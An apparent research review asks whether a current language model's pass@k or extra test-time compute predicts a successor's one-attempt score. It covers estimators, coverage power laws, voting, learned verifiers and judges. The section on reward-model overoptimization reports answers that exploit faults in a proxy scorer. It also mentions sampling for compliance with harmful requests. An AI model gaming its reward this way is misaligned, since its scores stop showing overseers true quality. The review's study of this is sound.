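# Whether repeated sampling and extra test-time compute predict what the next AI model does in one attempt

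## The question and the measures it uses

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and most systems choose each piece partly by chance. The same model can therefore get a problem right on one try and wrong on the next, so its ability to solve that problem is described by a success rate. Users can improve the odds of a correct answer by using more computation, either to let the model try many times or to let it reason for longer. Some researchers treat the results as a preview of the next model. They think it may achieve in one attempt what today's model achieves in a hundred. Whether they are right matters to people who forecast AI progress and to people who test models for dangerous abilities.

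In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) tested whether three models could find a flaw he already knew about in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave each model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code, asked it to look for that class of bug, and ran the request 100 times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw, its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found it in 3 runs, and OpenAI's o3 found it in 8.

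The question is what those 3 successes imply about the next model's first attempt. They may mean that Sonnet 3.7 can already do the task and that its successor only has to do it more reliably. But a forecaster who had run the same test on the model before Sonnet 3.7 would have seen no successes, and might have concluded that the task was out of reach just before a model managed it.

A hundred attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent fails all 100 attempts about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and a model with a true rate of 1 percent does so more than one time in three, so zero successes in 100 is poor evidence that a model can't do the task. If a model succeeds 3 times in 100, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate still runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

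Heelan also had a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Besides its 8 correct reports, o3 filed 28 false ones, and a user who did not already know the answer would have had to sort them. When Heelan enlarged the code to about 12,000 lines, o3's successes fell from 8 in 100 to 1. A success rate depends on the prompt and the material as well as the model, so comparing an old model with a new one means little unless the prompt and material stay the same.

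### Counting successes

An *attempt*, or *sample*, is one complete answer that a model generates, with randomness, for one problem. The *per-problem success rate*, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@1* is the average of p over a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and it is what most people mean when they say a model scores 40 percent. *Pass@k*, also called *coverage*, is the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as judged by a correct checker.

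In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) write the chance of solving a single problem at least once in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. They assume that the attempts are independent and that p stays constant, which excludes methods that show the model its earlier failures and have it revise.

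*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k familiar. The paper presented Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and reported its results on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, decide whether an attempt is right. Three of the paper's example problems have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so pass@1 over these three is 0.36. With 100 attempts, the first two problems are almost certain to be solved, the third has a 39 percent chance, and the average rises to 0.80. Most of that gain comes from the problem with the 0.17 success rate. Over the whole of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100.

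Nobody observes p directly, so pass@k needs an estimate. An evaluator could draw k attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts (200 in their tests), count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Take 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, and let k be 5. There are C(8, 5) = 56 groups made up wholly of failures, out of C(10, 5) = 252 groups in all, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

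Chen and colleagues prove that putting an observed rate straight into the formula for a known p gives a biased estimate. With the observed rate of 2 in 10, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. The bias is easier to see with a fair coin, where the true chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.75. If the rate of heads is estimated from two tosses, the shortcut gives 0 a quarter of the time, 0.75 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.625. The counting formula gives 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.75.

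The formula needs at least k attempts on every problem, which takes a lot of compute when k is large. Kazdan and colleagues therefore fit a statistical distribution to the success rates of a benchmark's problems and extrapolate from a small sample to many attempts. Their method forecasts how the same model would do with more attempts, so even accurate forecasts would not show that pass@k predicts how later models perform.

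Any comparison of pass@1 with pass@k also depends on temperature, a parameter evaluators set to control how much randomness goes into an attempt. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because varied attempts help only when one success among many is enough.

The measure is older than Codex. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into working code and reported a "success rate at B", the share of programs they got right within B trials. A budget of 100 trials raised it from 25.6 to 44.7 percent. They tried candidate programs from the most probable downwards and used compiler errors to redirect the search, so their trials were not random draws.

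### From many attempts to one answer

Pass@k depends on someone being able to tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle who already knows the tests choose an attempt. Outside a benchmark, a *verifier* makes that choice. A verifier is anything that judges attempts, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or another model.

In *best-of-n*, a scoring method ranks n attempts and the system submits the top one. Stiennon and colleagues used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They sampled n summaries, scored them with a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and kept the one with the highest score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues did the same in *WebGPT* (2021) with 4, 16 or 64 answers from a system that browses the web before it replies. They noted that the method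 needs no further training but uses more computation when answering.

In *majority voting*, the system generates many attempts and submits the most frequent final answer, so it needs no scorer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for reasoning problems. With 40 attempts per problem, majority voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The method works when separate attempts can produce the same answer, as they can with numbers but not with essays.

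*Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses while answering, whether for more attempts or for longer reasoning, and *inference scaling* is the measured rise in performance as it grows. A *base model* is a model after pretraining on text and before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which the model generates attempts, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and only the right ones earn a reward. If every attempt at a problem fails, none earns a reward, which is one reason to expect rare successes to matter for the next model. Researchers dispute whether RLVR only raises pass@1 (*sharpening*) or also raises pass@k at large k, so that the trained model solves problems that were previously out of reach (*expansion*).

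### The preview claim

Greg Burnham made the clearest case for using today's occasional successes to predict what later models will do. His article *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. He argued that if today's models can "generate the right ideas to solve a problem at all", tomorrow's models are more likely to solve it reliably. He thought that counting the problems any model had solved at least once gave a somewhat more concrete view of the future than extrapolating past scores.

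This claim is modest because "more likely" specifies no number or date. One can accept it without believing the stronger reading, that a current model's pass@100 roughly equals its successor's pass@1, which needs separate evidence.

Burnham offers a crude model under which the modest claim might be true. In it, a solution takes a number of steps, and the system gets each one right with the same probability. Ten steps at 70 percent each give a success rate of about 3 percent, much like Sonnet 3.7's in Heelan's test. At 90 percent each, the success rate is 35 percent. A rare success would then be a sign that the system is already fairly good at every step, and that a moderate improvement in each would raise the success rate a lot. But nine easy steps and one that the system gets right only by luck could equally produce the 3 percent rate, and the rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.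 In the second case, improving the easy steps would not help, and the successor would have to get better at the one step its predecessor could hardly do.

Burnham acknowledges the related limit that sampling cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. In his example, a model must get ten steps right and has a 50 percent chance at each. It needs about 709 attempts for a 50 percent chance of at least one success, and he would still count such a problem as within reach.

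A later pair of models fits the claim. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at one security task twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the later Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They say they did not explicitly train it for such work. But people publish pairs like this because the jump is striking, and they don't announce the occasional successes that later models did not make reliable. A fair test must start with all the problems the old model solved occasionally and count how many the new one solves reliably.

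### What a preview could predict, and how it could fail

A preview is a current model's result with many attempts or extra test-time compute, read as a prediction of a successor's pass@1. People may want different things from it. A forecaster wants the successor's score. A developer choosing one of several candidate models for further training needs only their ranking, which would be unaffected if every preview were twice too high. A safety evaluator may care most about which problems the successor will solve. Even a correct score can mislead the evaluator, because if the old model solves 60 of 100 problems in the preview and the successor also solves 60, a third of the successor's 60 may be problems the old model never solved.

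The word "successor" also covers two situations. Sometimes developers train the same base model further, as Lambert and colleagues did openly with Meta's Llama 3.1. Their largest model scored 63.4 percent on a mathematics benchmark after fine-tuning on worked examples, 59.9 after training on preferences between answers, and 67.3 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this case, the old model's successes can be used directly to train the new one. Other times developers pretrain a new model, whose data, size and architecture may all differ. The old model's rare successes are then relevant only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both models. A commercial model's version number does not indicate which kind of successor it is.

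A preview can be too high because the successes were lucky. Ten blind guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94 percent of the time, so Burnham limits his argument to benchmarks where guessing scores close to zero. A preview can also be too high because the successes are real but nobody can pick them out. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per problem from a small Llama model on competition mathematics. At least one attempt was right on 98.44 percent of the problems, but choosing among the attempts by voting or with a reward model gave the right answer on no more than 41.41 percent.

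Training a model against a reward model can also improve its answers less than using the reward model to pick the best of many samples. Nakano and colleagues had people compare answers with those of their starting model. People preferred the best of 64 answers 68 percent of the time, but preferred single answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58 percent of the time. Using the best-of-64 result to predict how well the trained version would do in one attempt would have given too high an estimate.

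The opposite error arises when the successor has abilities that its predecessor would not have shown with any amount of sampling. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of their competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, whereas Google's small Gemma-2B solved 7.1 percent. They suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Neither family is the successor of the other, but a model about to be replaced may also score zero under repeated sampling because of a gap in its training data that the next developer fills.

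Finally, a preview may come true and still be useless. Scores on most benchmarks rise from one model to the next, so almost any figure above the present score will eventually look like a correct prediction. Codex's 70.2 percent with a hundred attempts was a poor guide to Codex-S, the same model after further fine-tuning, which solved 37.7 percent with one attempt. The 70.2 percent figure also comes with no date by which a later model should match it. To be useful, a preview has to be closer to the pass@1 of a specified successor than a trend line through the pass@1 scores of earlier models.

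## How success grows with the number of attempts

A model can have the same pass@1 on two benchmarks but very different results under repeated sampling. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on the first benchmark in one attempt. The probability that a hundred attempts at a problem all fail is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000, so pass@100 is almost 100 percent. On the second benchmark, the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 10 percent. Someone who used pass@100 to predict the next model's pass@1 would expect that model to solve almost every problem on the first benchmark and make no progress on the second.

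Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. Brown and colleagues repeatedly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model was right in more than 75 percent of its attempts on 84 of the problems, in 25 to 75 percent on 29, in 10 to 25 percent on 10, and in less than 10 percent on the remaining 5. Extra attempts add almost nothing on the 84 easy problems. As k grows, pass@k depends more and more on the few problems with success rates close to zero.

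### The measurements

*Large Language Monkeys* is still the usual reference for results over thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four tasks: GSM8K, the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark, formal proofs that a proof checker can verify, and competitive programming. The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub. For this task they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per fault, because each attempt was a full session of searching and editing code. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, without access to the others.

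Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43 percent. On the other four tasks, both Llama models started below the single-attempt score of OpenAI's GPT-4o but passed it with more attempts. Some of the weakest models had some of the steepest gains. Pythia-160M solved 0.27 percent of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000, though only the final answer counted, so some correct answers may have been guesses. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but few people have published results with 10,000 attempts per problem, and later theoretical work has repeatedly used this data.

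To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues fit the formula

log(c) ≈ a·k^b,

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100 percent. With one attempt k^b equals 1, so a is the logarithm of the fitted pass@1. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and c approaches 1.

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The natural logarithm of coverage therefore went from −0.188 to −0.016, which corresponds to a b of about −0.54. When coverage is high, this logarithm without its minus sign nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share to a little under a third of what it was. Many of the curves look almost straight over the middle of their range when plotted against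 the logarithm of k, meaning that each tenfold increase there adds a similar number of percentage points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs clearly depart from the formula.

### Models of one family

One result in the paper comes close to the preview claim. Models from the same family had S-shaped coverage curves when attempts were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the curves had similar slopes but were shifted sideways. Brown and colleagues found how many attempts each weaker model needed to match the family's best pass@1, then shifted its curve left by that factor. The curves then roughly coincided. So if a small model needs 20 attempts to match one attempt by the largest, it needs about 200 to match ten.

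A curve that starts below a score and ends above it must cross it, so finding a k that matches is trivial. But the similar shape is informative, because it means that, on a given task, using the larger model has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. This would happen if the larger model raised the success rate p of every hard problem by the same factor. When p is small, the chance of success within k attempts depends almost entirely on the product of p and k, so multiplying every p by 20 has almost the same effect as multiplying k by 20.

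The number of attempts the 8-billion-parameter Llama needs to match one by the 70-billion-parameter Llama depends on the task. An attempt by the large model takes roughly nine times as much computation if their answers are about equally long. On GSM8K, MATH and formal proofs, the small model always had higher coverage for the same computation, so it needed fewer than about nine attempts. On competitive programming, the large model was almost always ahead, so the small one usually needed more than nine.

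These families also consist mostly of models of different sizes from the same generation. A successor trained on new data may improve on some kinds of problem but not others, and a sideways shift would not describe that.

### Where the power law comes from

In the fitted formula, the logarithm of coverage follows a power law in k, so multiplying k by ten always shrinks it by the same factor. For a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law, because each additional attempt multiplies the chance by 1 − p.

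Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. They confirmed that individual problems follow the exponential, using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and attempts to make commercial models comply with harmful requests. (Forecasts of rare harmful outputs rely on the same mathematics.) This result was almost guaranteed, because separate attempts from an unchanged prompt are independent. They attribute the slower aggregate curve to a benchmark's many problems with success rates near zero, which need very different numbers of attempts before a success becomes likely.

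Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, with success rates per attempt of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Coverage is 19 percent at 10 attempts, 43 percent at 100, 68 percent at 1,000 and 91 percent at 10,000. Each group goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved as the number of attempts grows about tenfold, and the next group starts to be solved as the previous one finishes. Average coverage therefore rises by a nearly constant 23 to 25 points with each tenfold increase in attempts. Past 10,000 attempts, no harder group remains, and the share of unsolved problems falls exponentially.

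Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of success rates near zero has the form C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant once b is fixed. (Their b is positive, so it corresponds to −b in the earlier formula.) They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k requires this kind of pile-up near zero. The reason is fairly intuitive. After k attempts the unsolved problems are roughly those with p below 1/k, and under such a density their share is proportional to k^(−b). A smaller b means more problems crowded against zero and slower progress.

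The theory also explains an exception in the data on harmful requests. As the number of attempts grew, the average rate at which Llama 3 8B Instruct refused every attempt fell faster than any power law. The model had complied with every request within the sampling budget, so no group of near-impossible requests slowed the decline.

The power law therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Adding more very hard problems to a benchmark would change the same model's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to curves that follow a neat law. Neither reason is related to what the next model will be able to do.

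Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already obtained a similar curve from a simpler picture. It imagines a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a failure probability that varies between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For large k this gives

pass@k ≈ A·(1 − c·k^(−β)),

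where A is a ceiling on coverage, c is a constant, and β is smaller the more problems have failure rates close to 1. Fits to the data of Brown and colleagues gave a β of about 0.35. At that value, halving the remaining failures takes about seven times as many attempts.

The table below adds a benchmark of this kind to the two from the start of the section. The new benchmark has a β of 0.35, no ceiling below 100 percent, and the same 10 percent pass@1 as the other two.

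| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem at p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Success rates spread out, β = 0.35 | 10% | 41% | 72% | 87% | 94% |
| A tenth at p = 1, the rest at p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Levi also reproduced the curves at large k by assuming that all problems are equally hard but later attempts increasingly duplicate earlier ones, so that 1,000 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The shape of a coverage curve therefore can't establish why its growth slows. A spread of difficulty explains this data better, because the attempts were independent and some problems were plainly harder than others.

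### Estimating pass@k from few attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues extend a coverage curve from a small sample by fitting a distribution to the success rates and calculating the curve from it. The more obvious method is to plot the negative logarithm of coverage against k, both on logarithmic scales, and extend the straight line. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, the relative error from fitting a distribution was about a tenth of the straight line's. Equivalently, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

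Kazdan and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, later found faults in both methods. Regression assumes independent points, but the estimates of pass@k for different k come from the same attempts. The straight line can also fit the wrong trend. The unsolved share may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly, and a small number of attempts mostly shows the first. The earlier distribution method put too much weight on success rates near zero, so it underestimated coverage at large k.

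Their replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It also assigns each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, because the hard problems determine the curve at large numbers of attempts, and whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25 or 75 percent makes no difference there.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on competitive programming, MATH and a set of harmful requests. Using at most 10,000 attempts in total for a benchmark of 100 to 200 problems, they forecast pass@k for values of k up to 10,000, then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts on every problem. The straight-line method often predicted coverage above 100 percent. The new method was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', though this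 does not guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate.

Forecasts remain weakest for problems without a single success. In a synthetic test, half of 100 problems had a success rate of 30 percent and half were impossible, so coverage could never exceed 50 percent. When Kazdan and colleagues spread the attempts evenly, their estimator could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and overestimated coverage. Concentrating attempts on the hard problems corrected the error much faster. On a real benchmark with 80 attempts per problem, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 5,000 almost always looks impossible, yet 10,000 attempts would solve it 86 percent of the time. A forecast for 10,000 attempts therefore depends heavily on the distribution the statistician assumes for success rates too small to observe.

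### How a small improvement makes a rare success common

The best reason for a forecaster to care about a success rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from Burnham's model, which treats a solution as a chain of equally reliable steps. A ten-step solution succeeds once in 1,024 attempts when each step succeeds 50 percent of the time, once in 165 at 60 percent, about once in 9 at 80 percent and about once in 3 at 90 percent. If each of n steps has success rate q, the whole solution has success rate q^n, so a 1 percent relative improvement in q raises the success rate of a ten-step solution by about 10 percent.

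The same arithmetic makes pass@k hard to use as a forecast. Suppose an old model gets each step right half the time and its successor 90 percent of the time, and a benchmark has equal numbers of problems with 5, 10 and 20 steps.

| Steps in the problem | Old model, 1 attempt | Old model, 105 attempts | New model, 1 attempt | Attempts the old model needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
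| 5 | 3.1% | 96% | 59% | 28 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 35% | 439 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 12% | about 136,000 |
| Average | 1.1% | 35% | 35% | 105 |

With 105 attempts, the old model's coverage equals the new model's pass@1 of 35 percent, so a forecaster who happened to choose k = 105 would have predicted the overall score exactly. But the old model's coverage comes almost entirely from the short problems. The same forecast would have been far too high for those problems and would have given almost no indication that the new model would solve one in eight of the longest.

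This also conflicts with the idea that using a better model is equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. In the chain model, improving every step helps long problems much more than short ones, so the two models' curves have different shapes. The curves that Brown and colleagues report for model families suggest that the chain model exaggerates this difference, at least for models of one generation. The chain model ignores that real steps differ in difficulty and that a model can notice a mistake and go back, or find a shorter route.

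### Which k to choose

Using pass@k as a preview requires choosing a k, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. This includes a model that picks characters at random. At k = 1, the preview is just the current model's score.

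If a model's success rate on a problem is 1/k, it has about a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts. The chance is higher on easier problems and lower on harder ones, so pass@100 is roughly the share of problems on which the model's success rate exceeds 1 percent. Using pass@100 as a forecast assumes that the next model will solve about that share of problems in one attempt, but there is no general reason to set the threshold at 1 percent instead of 10 or 0.1 percent. The choice of k matters less where the pass@k curve levels off, as OpenAI's GPT-5's did on the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

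Results on SWE-bench Lite suggest that a weaker model's success rate over just a few attempts can approximate a stronger model's rate in one. With the same software around each model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 percent of the issues in five attempts, while GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7 percent in one. The stronger models were DeepSeek's contemporaries, not its successors, but a forecaster who used DeepSeek's 56 percent at 250 attempts to predict the next better model's single-attempt rate would have predicted about twice the actual figure.

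When k is very large, mistakes in the answer key can also distort scores. With 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one, and the key's answer to that one was wrong. The smaller, weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer as the key at least three times, so it scored higher at k = 10,000.

The most serious danger is choosing k after the successor's result is known. If the old model's curve eventually rises above the new score, some k will match that score exactly, so the match is no evidence that previews work. A fair test requires fixing k beforehand. The most defensible choice is probably the k that matched an earlier pair of models on the same benchmark, since the family curves give some reason to think the multiple is stable. A forecaster would then have to apply that k unchanged to the next pair.

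## Picking one answer: verifiers, voting and lucky guesses

To match a model's pass@k score, a user must run the model k times and then pick a correct answer whenever there is one. If a model answers a problem correctly in 3 of 100 attempts, the problem counts as solved under pass@100, but a user who submits one of the 100 answers at random has a 3 percent chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt.

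A perfect checker makes it easy to pick a right answer. For example, a program can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean, so a model can keep generating proofs until one passes. Best-of-n with such a checker scores the same as pass@n and stops improving only when coverage does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that it is acceptable for the checker to reject some correct proofs, because the model can try again. But the checker must never accept a wrong one, and most tasks have no checker that reliable.

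### Majority voting

Majority voting returns the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time because it tends to overlook the same condition, and scatters the rest of its answers. A vote over 100 attempts is right only about 11 percent of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right, even though ten attempts include at least one right answer 97 percent of the time. If no wrong answer came up more than 10 percent of the time, the right answer would win nearly every vote while still coming up only 30 percent of the time.

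With many attempts, the voting score approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most frequent one, so rare successes add nothing to it. Brown and colleagues found that voting and a reward model each gained less than one percentage point on MATH between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

Voting also works badly when a problem has several right answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested this on causal reasoning problems. With 32 attempts from a fine-tuned model, submitting the most common answer scored 32.5 percent, no better than with 16. Using a program to check the answers against formal rules raised the score from 20.6 percent with one attempt to 57.9 percent with 32, and going from 16 to 32 attempts still added about six points.

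### Learned scorers

Without such a program, developers can train a model to score attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. On new problems, submitting the highest-scored of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Performance improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. The researchers suggest that larger searches turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A later verifier, *V-STaR* (2024), clearly beat voting on GSM8K with up to 64 attempts, after which its lead began to shrink.

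Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline more carefully. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then picked the best of n answers by proxy score and looked up the gold score of the answer they had picked. It rose, reached a peak and fell, following

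R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain in gold score over an unselected answer, d measures how far selection shifts the model's answers from their original distribution, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The decline after that can take a great many attempts to appear, because d grows slowly, from about 1.9 for 100 attempts to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

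Part of the problem is statistical. If a proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring attempt probably ranks first partly because of a lucky error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half the gain in score is, on average, a gain in true quality. True quality would still rise with more attempts, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as answers that exploit a systematic fault in the proxy.

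More training data for the proxy helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 8,192 attempts. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. That square root rises by only 40 percent when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted about equally well.

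Best-of-n also doesn't reliably predict what training against the same reward model would achieve. In WebGPT it overestimated the result of training, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

Selection is also hardest on problems with few right attempts, which matter most for previewing the next model. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a pass@16 of 68.93 percent on a hard set of problems, but only 37.99 percent after selection by a form of weighted voting. When just one of the 16 attempts was right, weighted voting found it 4.9 percent of the time and picking the top-ranked attempt found it 14.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for a random choice.

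### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programmers usually check code with tests, but a wrong program can pass them. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1 percent of its attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests in 2 percent. Then one in three passing programs is correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change this ratio, so even with unlimited attempts, a program that passes has a one in three chance of being correct.

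To measure this effect, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to identify which accepted programs were correct. One program wrongly converted decimal numbers to integers and passed because the ordinary tests contained only integers. Weaker models more often produced incorrect programs that passed the ordinary tests. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap.

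They also calculated how many attempts a user should make when accepting a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard problems, where false positives are more common. When a wrong program did little harm, some models gained from many more attempts. The effect came largely from the problems with the poorest tests, which suggests that better tests would raise this limit considerably.

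Tests can be unreliable in other ways too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. Repeated sampling gives incorrect programs more chances to pass such tests by luck. In competitive programming, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. On those problems, a model had to find a correct solution that the tests would also accept.

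### Models as judges

When a task has no tests, developers often ask a language model to judge the attempts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured several models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. It ranged from 76.6 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Performance also depended on the wording of the prompt, and one prompt lowered it by 27.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

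A judge with 87.7 percent accuracy is useful when right answers are common but not when they are rare. Suppose it is equally accurate on right and wrong attempts. If half the attempts are right, 88 percent of those it accepts are right. If one attempt in 100 is right, the judge wrongly accepts about 12 of the 99 wrong ones, so only 7 percent of those it accepts are right. Asking the judge again would remove some random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

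A judge that is too weak can be worse than none. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model check another's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. When Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers it accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The paper attributes this to weak judges challenging answers they partly understand and accepting those they cannot assess. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest.

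Models are also poor judges of their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

A model's ability to check its own answers can improve with training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate checkers, while models trained only to produce solutions improved little at checking and sometimes got worse. A later system could therefore score higher with many attempts because it is better at picking the right answer, even if it can't solve any additional problems.

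### Lucky guesses

Checking a final answer against a correct key can't show whether it was solved or guessed. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random among these 1,000 values is right 0.1 percent of the time, but its pass@1,024 is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64 percent. The table shows how pass@1,024 depends on the number of possible answers, if all are equally likely.

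| Possible answers | 1 guess | 16 guesses | 256 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

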